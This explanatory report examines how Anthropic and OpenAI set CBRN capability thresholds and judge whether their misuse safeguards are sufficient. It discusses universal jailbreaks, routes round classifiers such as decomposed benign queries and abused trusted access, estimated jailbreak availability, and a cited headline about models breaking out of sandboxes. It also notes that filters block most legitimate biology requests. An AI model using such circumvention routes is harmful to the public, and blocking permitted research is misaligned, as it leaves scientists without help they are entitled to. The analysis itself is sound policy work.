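# Deployment controls for AI models that could help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

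## What uplift means and when controls are required

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kill by poison, by infection or toxins, by scattered radioactive material and by nuclear explosion, respectively. Governments treat them separately from conventional weapons because a single attack can kill on a scale that conventional weapons rarely reach. Building one takes materials, equipment and a lot of knowledge, some of which is dual-use, meaning that it serves medicine or industry as well as weapons development. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

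The AI models behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT now hold much of this knowledge and can also apply it to plan experiments, search the literature and suggest why a procedure failed. Both companies sell access to models that, by their own assessment, might help someone build a weapon. Their deployment controls include limits on what a model will answer, monitoring of accounts and special access for vetted scientists. These controls also hinder legitimate research, so neither company applies the full set to every model. Each has instead defined a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

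### Uplift and its baselines

The thresholds are attempts to define uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what their other tools allow. A model that recites a textbook gives almost none, since the person could find the textbook in a library. The amount of uplift therefore depends on what the person has available without the model.

Experimenters usually give their comparison group internet access, but OpenAI and Anthropic define their baselines by date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets the baseline for one threshold in a footnote, as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

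Fixing the baseline to a date matters because, if the baseline were whatever else is on the market today, any developer could claim zero uplift as soon as a rival had released a comparable model, and all of them could claim it at once. A fixed baseline prevents this but is less realistic, because a model can count as giving large uplift in 2026 even if an attacker could get similar help from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

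Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how a model could help someone make a weapon. Biosecurity specialists told the company that the work requires extensive knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has at least one bottleneck. A model would help mostly by assisting repeatedly over a long project. Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards at long chains of help and accepted that isolated, widely available facts might get through.

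Someone who wants that assistance can try to get round the restrictions on the product, or can steal the model. Deployment safeguards deal with misuse of the product. A separate set of security controls protects the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, because a thief who holds them can run the model with no filter, no monitoring and no account to ban. When it introduced its stronger protections in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, among them a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. The cap helps because the files are so large. For weapons made by novices, though, the company put theft second. Its reasoning, in the policy's change log, was that the danger comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is a likelier way for that to happen. (A universal jailbreak is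 a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across most questions in a domain.)

### The thresholds

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, in force in May 2025, covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to produce, obtain or deploy CBRN weapons. The company's example of a basic STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) background is an undergraduate degree. A model at this level needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a package of deployment and security safeguards with its own criteria. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a higher threshold for models that could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state programme.

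In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the earlier thresholds with two new ones. It calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany each model.

CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons, which people already know how to make. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Like CBRN-3, CB-1 considers help given to a science graduate, but it adds the condition on severity and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

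OpenAI also has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and so enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The Critical level has two alternative tests:

- the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, the class for pathogens that kill many and spread easily;
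- the model, connected to tools and equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model to outside users. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. When OpenAI published a companion document for regulators in May 2026, it called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

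The High and CB-1 thresholds describe nearly the same thing. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the High definition doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. "Significantly help" in CB-1 doesn't specify this either, so two evaluators could both follow the text and still reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

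The thresholds also don't cover all CBRN weapons equally, and in practice most of the resulting controls apply to biology. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, which means it studies them but has not set a High or Critical level for them. It plans any response to those threats with the US government because classified information is involved. Within its biological and chemical category, it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both. Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters covered only biological weapons.

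### The rewording of CB-2

The original version of CB-2 lasted about three months. In the February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a definition under which a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. The policy gives the example of a hypothetical team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes. With only the AI of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to take a novel weapon from design to deployment. A model reaches the threshold if it lets the team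 do this without that recruit.

The new CB-2 wording lowers the severity threshold but narrows the kind of help that counts. Harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, where the February text required far worse. But a model that saves an expert team months of work and catches its mistakes, which is significant help by any ordinary reading, stays below CB-2 if it can't replace the rare specialist. The wording is also poorly suited to the case of a team that already has its specialist and wants to go faster. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, does count help given to an expert.

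ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of the change, reports that Anthropic regards it as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept in full. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but still placed it below CB-2. Under the February wording, that uplift finding would have met most of the definition, and Anthropic would have had to rely on the severity clause. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepted substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about a threshold that covers no other path.

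Crossing the CB-2 threshold would change Anthropic's commitments less than one might expect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both chemical and biological thresholds. Crossing CB-2 would extend coverage to more kinds of use and add work on early detection, which Anthropic would share with policymakers. The stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry. They say a developer should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model, and should protect the weights at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic states that it cannot promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

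### Precautionary activation

Both companies switched safeguards on without waiting for proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to apply the stronger standard unless it could make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that did not meet that standard. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model describes many tests, including trials of whether people plan the acquisition of a weapon better with the model's help, questioning by experts, virology problems and a test on evading the screening of DNA orders. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks used as substitutes for weapons work. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from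 any model they had tested before. Anthropic acknowledged that none of this established that the model met the CBRN-3 threshold. It activated ASL-3 because it could not rule the threshold out, and kept the option of removing the protections if later work showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same launch, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

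OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It turned on the safeguards for the High level of biological and chemical capability without having established that the model had reached it. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a coming model.

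There are practical reasons for this approach beyond general caution. Anthropic observed that reaching a verdict takes longer as a model gets closer to the threshold, so a developer that waits for certainty will be releasing models in the meantime. Activating the controls early also gave the company time to find faults in its filters before it depended on them. The drawback is that outsiders can learn very little about what a model can do from the label "treated as above the threshold", because a model may carry it either because it is dangerous or because the tests were inconclusive.

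### Where current models stand

Anthropic's language was firmer by 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same two conclusions. It says that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

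Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, announced the two newest models. Anthropic did not find that they crossed CB-2, and thezvi agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Date (2026) | CB-2 verdict | Biological safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Below | Expanded set on Fable | Anthropic |
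| Claude Opus 5 | July | Below; treated as CB-1 | Same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | Below, with some uncertainty; has CB-1 capabilities | Same as Fable 5 on Fable; looser on Mythos, for vetted users | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Below; treated as CB-1 | Expanded set, as on Fable 5 and 5.1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Below | Strong biology safeguards on Fable; looser on Mythos, for vetted users | Anthropic, thezvi |

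Smaller models can provide less uplift. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might help others.

Models with the same verdict in the table can have different safeguards. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have the same formal status, but only Opus 5.5 has the expanded biological restrictions. Users can see the difference when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, as it does for most biology research tasks, and Opus 5 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The thresholds therefore set minimum safeguards, and Anthropic decides model by model whether to add more.

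### Whether the uplift is real

Only one published randomized trial has tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work with AI models or with the internet alone on a set of laboratory tasks that together stood in for work with viruses. The main endpoint, fixed in advance, was completing the whole workflow. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

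Almost everyone failed, and comparing four successes with five can reveal only a very large effect. In a post-hoc analysis, chosen after the data were in, Hong and colleagues pooled results across the separate tasks and estimated that the success rate at a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI help, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI help lowered a novice's chances, and the high end that it more than doubled them, which would worry biosecurity officials. The trial gives good reason to doubt that models of that period turned beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none.

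The models in the trial came from the same period as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the trial is the best available check on the companies' 2025 decisions. Its results suggest that the companies turned on their safeguards before anyone could measure substantial novice uplift in a laboratory. A precautionary rule should have this effect, but the early restrictions may also have burdened researchers for little immediate gain in safety.

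The result cannot be assumed to hold for 2026 models, because they are much more capable and people have more practice using them. It also does not apply to CB-2, which is about trained teams, because the participants were novices. No one appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

Most of the evidence on later models comes from written tasks. Anthropic ran two trials with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In one, participants wrote a virology protocol, and graders counted the critical failures, meaning errors that would make the work fail. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a secondary summary, gives averages of 11.6 failures with the internet only, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The drop of more than 60% from the internet baseline is a far clearer effect than any in the laboratory trial. In the other trial,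 which looked at novel threats, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and credibly executable, according to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*. A better written protocol does help, but Hong and colleagues' participants mostly failed at the laboratory work itself, and a count of errors on paper cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to the laboratory.

To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 on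 feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. The time savings are participants' and graders' opinions about what would have happened without the model, so they deserve less weight than results from a measured control group. If these estimates are right, the model speeds experts up a great deal but cannot yet be trusted to choose a workable plan. That combination falls below the CB-2 threshold as worded in May.

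It is hard to say how far below the threshold this is. thezvi complained that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered it. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May, two days after the threshold took its present form.

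## What a deployment standard demands and how a developer argues it is met

Once a developer treats a model as above a capability threshold, it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard in Anthropic's May 2025 policy required safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's CBRN abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the company's argument that it had met the standard.

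### The seven criteria

Some of the safeguards in the table below need explaining. Classifier guards are separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block the forbidden ones. Offline monitoring is a slower analysis of stored conversations. Red-teaming means testing safeguards by trying to defeat them. In a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders who report a working jailbreak.

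| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Evidence it published |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A compelling case that it had mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse | A summary; the details are internal |
| Defense in depth | A series of layers, each designed to catch what might pass the one before | Training to refuse; classifier guards; bounties, threat intelligence and offline monitoring behind them |
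| Red-teaming | Attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe | A public challenge against earlier classifiers; tests of the release candidates |
| Rapid remediation | It will find and fix breaches before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability | A response plan; an experiment in retraining classifiers |
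| Monitoring | Evidence, specified in advance, that would show the risk is within the accepted range, and a regular review | A list of conditions to watch; reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Rules for sharing a less restricted version, with other controls that give equivalent assurance | A short description of manual vetting |
| Third-party environments | How its models meet the other criteria on a partner's systems | None; the documentation is internal |

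Red-teaming can be tested most directly, because the company can pay skilled people to attack the system and count how many succeed. But the large public challenge tested earlier classifiers built to block questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic released smaller ones and warned that they might be less robust.

The evidence for defense in depth is mostly a list of layers. Layers multiply protection only if they fail for different reasons. If a prompt gets past both the model's refusals and the classifiers, the two layers protect no better than one against that prompt. Anthropic published no figure for how often one layer catches what another misses, though it planned to run its offline monitoring on the bug bounty systems to test whether it detected the successful attackers.

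For monitoring, Anthropic listed developments that would make it reconsider, such as a change in how long an attacker needs the model, public jailbreaks, leaked credentials, or a black-market price for jailbreaks above what the bounty pays. If one of these could materially weaken the company's argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The public version of the list has no numerical triggers, so it only loosely meets the criterion, which calls for evidence specified in advance.

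Threat modeling matters most because Anthropic chose its other safeguards to fit the threats it had identified. It consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has good reason to keep the results secret, since a detailed account of the easiest routes to a weapon would help an attacker, but this means outsiders have to trust that it identified the right threats.

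### The argument for sufficiency

The public case has four steps:

1. A non-expert needs substantial and persistent guidance to make and use a weapon, which means dozens of queries over weeks or months.
2. To get that much guidance from a guarded model, they need a universal jailbreak, and one that leaves the answers detailed and correct.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic can usually learn of them and close them quickly.
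4. Safeguards that keep these jailbreaks rare and short-lived therefore put a significant obstacle in the likeliest path to harm, and this satisfies the standard.

The second step follows from the first because partial jailbreaks become tedious over a long project. A user has to rework a jailbreak that works on one question before it works on the next, and a jailbreak that makes the model vague or inaccurate gives a novice little useful help. Anthropic calls the dangerous kind "highly effective universal jailbreaks" and notes that both universality and effectiveness are matters of degree.

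The developer's evidence for the third step is that successful red-teamers needed about 50 hours on average to beat an earlier system, and that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. It also expected fewer people to look for jailbreaks. The classifiers block a small range of uses, and scientists whose work they obstruct can apply for an exemption, so most users have little to gain from defeating them.

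Anthropic also tested how much using a jailbreak reduces the quality of the help an attacker gets from a model. It split 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours, over two or three days, to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did not do significantly better than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

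With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much as this one did.

### Seven threat variants

Anthropic considered seven ways in which an attacker might get the help anyway:

- **A public jailbreak.** The attacker finds one with an ordinary internet search. Anthropic treated this as the most important case, because many such jailbreaks existed for models without classifier guards.
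- **A jailbreak of their own.** The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers or people who post jailbreaks online do.
- **A jailbreak bought privately.** The seller would have to deal only with buyers who don't reveal it or claim the bounty, and the purchase itself might expose the attacker.
- **An abused exemption.** The attacker gets approved as a trusted user or steals a trusted customer's access key. Anthropic relied on vetting, monitoring of these customers and searches for leaked keys.
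- **Stolen weights for private use.** The company's security controls make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers.
- **Stolen weights that a thief passes on.** The thief would also have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.
- **Innocent-looking questions.** The attacker assembles what they need from seemingly benign topics. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to block the approach.

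The company judged every route except the public jailbreak unlikely, but its evidence for these judgments varies in quality. For innocent-looking questions, it describes what the classifiers are meant to do, but the public case includes no test of that route.

The answer to self-made jailbreaks depends on someone else finding the same weakness soon. That is plausible if a system has few weaknesses and many people are searching. If it has many, an attacker could use one for months while bounty hunters report others. The bounty, which paid up to $26,000 in 2025, helps only while it is worth more to a finder than selling the weakness privately.

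### What "1 day out of 5–10" means

Anthropic estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", probably with some loss of quality. It listed its reasons but published no calculation. If each jailbreak lasted five days before a fix, the estimate would allow for a new one about every 25 to 50 days.

Over a 60-day project, one day in ten is 6 days and one day in five is 12. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how the attacker needs to use the model.

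Someone who needs help every day would go without it for 48 to 54 of the 60 days. In this case the safeguards nearly stop the project, and the company's conclusion is well supported.

Most projects probably need help at intervals, when a step fails. If we assume for simplicity that the open days fall at random, the attacker would wait 4 to 9 days on average for each new answer, and ten setbacks would add 40 to 90 days. The 60-day project would then take roughly 100 to 150 days, which gives the authorities and the company more time to notice it but doesn't prevent it. The number of questions would hardly constrain the attacker, who could ask 50 in 6 to 12 days at four to eight a day.

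The estimate is least reassuring if one day with the model is enough to produce a plan that the attacker can carry out alone. If a public jailbreak is available on one day in ten, the chance of at least one such day in 60 is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8%. To reduce that chance to 10%, Anthropic would have to limit public jailbreaks to about one day in 570.

In practice, open days would come in runs, because a published jailbreak works until someone fixes it. If a ten-day run occurred about once every 100 days, an attacker would have only about an even chance of encountering one in a given 60-day period. But a patient attacker could wait for a run before starting.

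Anthropic acknowledged that non-experts might quickly obtain a very useful plan and then carry it out over a longer period without the model, and said it had no confident view of how likely this was. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because, it reasoned, anyone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice. The classifiers should still reduce the risk, since they try to block short requests too, but the company accepted that they offer less protection against these threats and against routes to a weapon other than those it had concentrated on.

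The company's own trial is some evidence against the exclusion, because two days with an unguarded model significantly improved novices' plans. But a plan still has to be carried out, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices mostly failed at the bench whatever help they had. It is therefore reasonable to assume that most would-be attackers would depend on the model for a long time. The assumption is weaker for the few who already have laboratory skills and lack only the plan.

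The estimate also leaves out failures of Anthropic's own systems. In a footnote, the company said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat that period as somewhat worse than one with a jailbreak available. It expected such events to be rare.

### How strictly to read the standard

"Robust to persistent attempts" could mean many things, and Anthropic chose a largely qualitative meaning. It had to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals to a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in them. The company gave several reasons for this:

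- No real-world statistics exist from which to calculate the risk that a model contributes to an attack, so a numerical target for that risk would be guesswork.
- When the company made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. It saw its task as ending that situation.
- The standard itself calls for monitoring and rapid fixes, which would be pointless if it demanded defenses that never fail.
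- The policy describes risk governance as "proportional" and "iterative", and very restrictive measures could cost more than they are worth.

Anthropic rightly rejected the views that it must guard against every path, however unlikely, and that its safeguards must be 100% effective. No deployed system could meet either standard. But the wording of the criteria suggests a standard somewhere between a significant obstacle and perfection. The remediation criterion required fixes prompt enough to keep the system "from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm". An attacker who has unblocked access for six days of a 60-day project has met an obstacle, but may still have gained meaningful help.

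Under a stricter reading, the developer could set limits on things it can measure, such as the hours of skilled work a jailbreak takes or the share of days on which one is public, and say in advance what it will do if it misses them. It would not have to calculate the probability of an attack. The estimate of one day in five to ten shows that Anthropic was already thinking in these terms, but it said only that it would consider costly remedies if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected.

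The best argument for the looser reading is that making jailbreaks rarer can mean blocking more legitimate biology, and nobody can yet say how much each extra refusal improves safety. That is a reason to set the limits carefully and revise them, but it doesn't explain why a company should have none.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI may release a model with High capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that describes the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. Staff are also supposed to choose a measure and a passing score for each safeguard.

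For misuse, the company has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, even with jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, people and automated systems will stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who have access will not use it for this purpose.

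OpenAI's case can therefore hold even if a jailbreak succeeds, provided monitoring catches the person in time. The framework suggests ways to test each claim, such as measuring the resources red-teamers need to succeed and the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak, or checking whether testers can open a given number of accounts without detection. OpenAI offers these as examples and does not commit to any particular one.

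OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. OpenAI did improve its method by assessing each safeguard separately instead of rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. But the framework gives no passing scores, and AI Lab Watch called the High standard "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Anthropic's standard has the same weakness, although the company's published report at least includes an estimate that outsiders can dispute.

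OpenAI's own executives make the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

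Rivals' behavior can also affect the result, even though the baseline for capability is fixed at 2021. When the advisory group judges safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

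This test may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) focuses on monitoring, alignment and containment during training, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards from early research to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new definition of sufficient safeguards for biology.

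### From required safeguards to company plans

Anthropic replaced its standard in version 3 of its policy, from February 2026. Earlier versions described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 dropped that language. For each threshold, it lists in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

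For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's minimum is ASL-3 protections, including classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones. It also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither their products nor stolen model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, and it makes no such prediction for novel weapons.

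Anthropic's current text no longer includes the seven criteria. Anthropic found that fixing a list of controls for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. For biology, the remaining binding requirement is a minimum level of safeguards, whereas the old standard required evidence about what attackers could do. Safeguards can stay at that minimum while protection declines, because a filter as robust as the one from May 2025 provides less safety if attackers have learned to beat it or if the model behind it has become more dangerous.

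Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. As a second reason, GovAI reports that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause.

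The earlier promise was also less firm than many readers thought. From its second version on, the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. GovAI faults Anthropic for giving the impression that the commitment was binding and not correcting that impression.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the value of the old safety levels lay in tying the company's hands. Anthropic would have to do the expensive thing or admit that it had not. Under the new policy it promises a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. thezvi also objected that nothing in the policy works as a gate before deployment.

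Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, acknowledging that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment and recommending that third parties eventually judge the arguments. thezvi accepts that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases would create other dangers.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't yet do the same. These promises hardly cover biological risks, because they apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could cross both the chemical and biological thresholds without triggering either promise. The promises also don't cover the situation thezvi considers most likely, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards.

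The company has replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers it an advantage that a Risk Report cannot block a release, because the people who write it then have less reason to slant their conclusions.

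Researchers at GovAI were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred that it state its limits openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without being as transparent. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should be pushing harder for regulation.

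The new mechanisms have a short record. One Roadmap goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the chemical and biological classifiers that would match or beat all the bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on the biological classifiers that ran from April to September. Anthropic set a specific goal and named the test in advance, which it had not done under the monitoring criterion in 2025, but it also graded the result itself.

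The Risk Report of August 2026 is better evidence of candor. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict. The gap had lasted 11 months by then, far longer than the 2025 estimate of jailbreak availability had allowed for.

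## Which uses are restricted

A filter can only enforce a written rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both start by banning users from causing harm with their products. They then translate this general ban into categories of scientific questions, which software can use to classify a piece of text without knowing who wrote it or why.

### The ban in the usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who reach it through another company's product. It forbids them to design, produce, acquire or deploy biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ban also covers precursors, delivery mechanisms and "weapons-critical technology", which Anthropic illustrates with nuclear examples such as enrichment. A separate clause forbids work to change properties of biological or chemical agents, such as lethality, transmissibility or resistance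 to medical countermeasures. Anthropic can warn users who break these rules, limit their access or close their accounts.

Anthropic's wording has become more specific. Before August 2025, it banned weapons and "dangerous materials" in general terms. That month it named the four CBRN types for the first time, according to a comparison on the technology site Digitpatrox. In the April 2026 text recorded in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the only modifications mentioned in the CBRN clause were those for evading detection or countermeasures. The current version, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, adds modifications to lethality, transmissibility, virulence and persistence in the environment.

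Taken literally, the new clause covers a good deal of medicine. Some vaccines contain a live virus that scientists have made less virulent, which counts as adjusting its virulence. Anthropic's ban on hacking has an explicit exception for authorized security research, but its weapons ban has no equivalent for biologists. The weapons ban's heading shows that it targets weapons, and Anthropic states elsewhere in the policy that it does not exclude any industry as such. A human reader would not apply the clause to a vaccine maker, but a classifier needs more exact instructions.

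Anthropic also does not treat every blocked request as a policy violation. Since June 2026, it has blocked far more biology requests on its most capable public models than its policy forbids.

### From purpose to content

The ban depends largely on the user's purpose, which a model usually can't detect. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The companies therefore sort requests mainly by what an answer would contain.

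For its 2025 classifiers, Anthropic divided uses of its models into prohibited ones, ones that could be legitimate but were also relevant to the threats it had identified, and clearly permitted ones. It called the resulting set of rules a constitution and used it to train the filters. OpenAI drew up a similar scheme for ChatGPT agent. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes it as a traffic light:

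- **Red** content is direct help with weapons development that has no legitimate purpose. The system blocks it immediately.
- **Yellow** content could be dangerous but may also have scientific uses. It gets careful review and usually only a general answer.
- **Green** content is basic scientific explanation, which the model can usually share.

Both companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training is the main safeguard for some of Anthropic's weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 still had the older ASL-2 protections, which include "harmlessness training" but not the classifier guards that ASL-3 adds.

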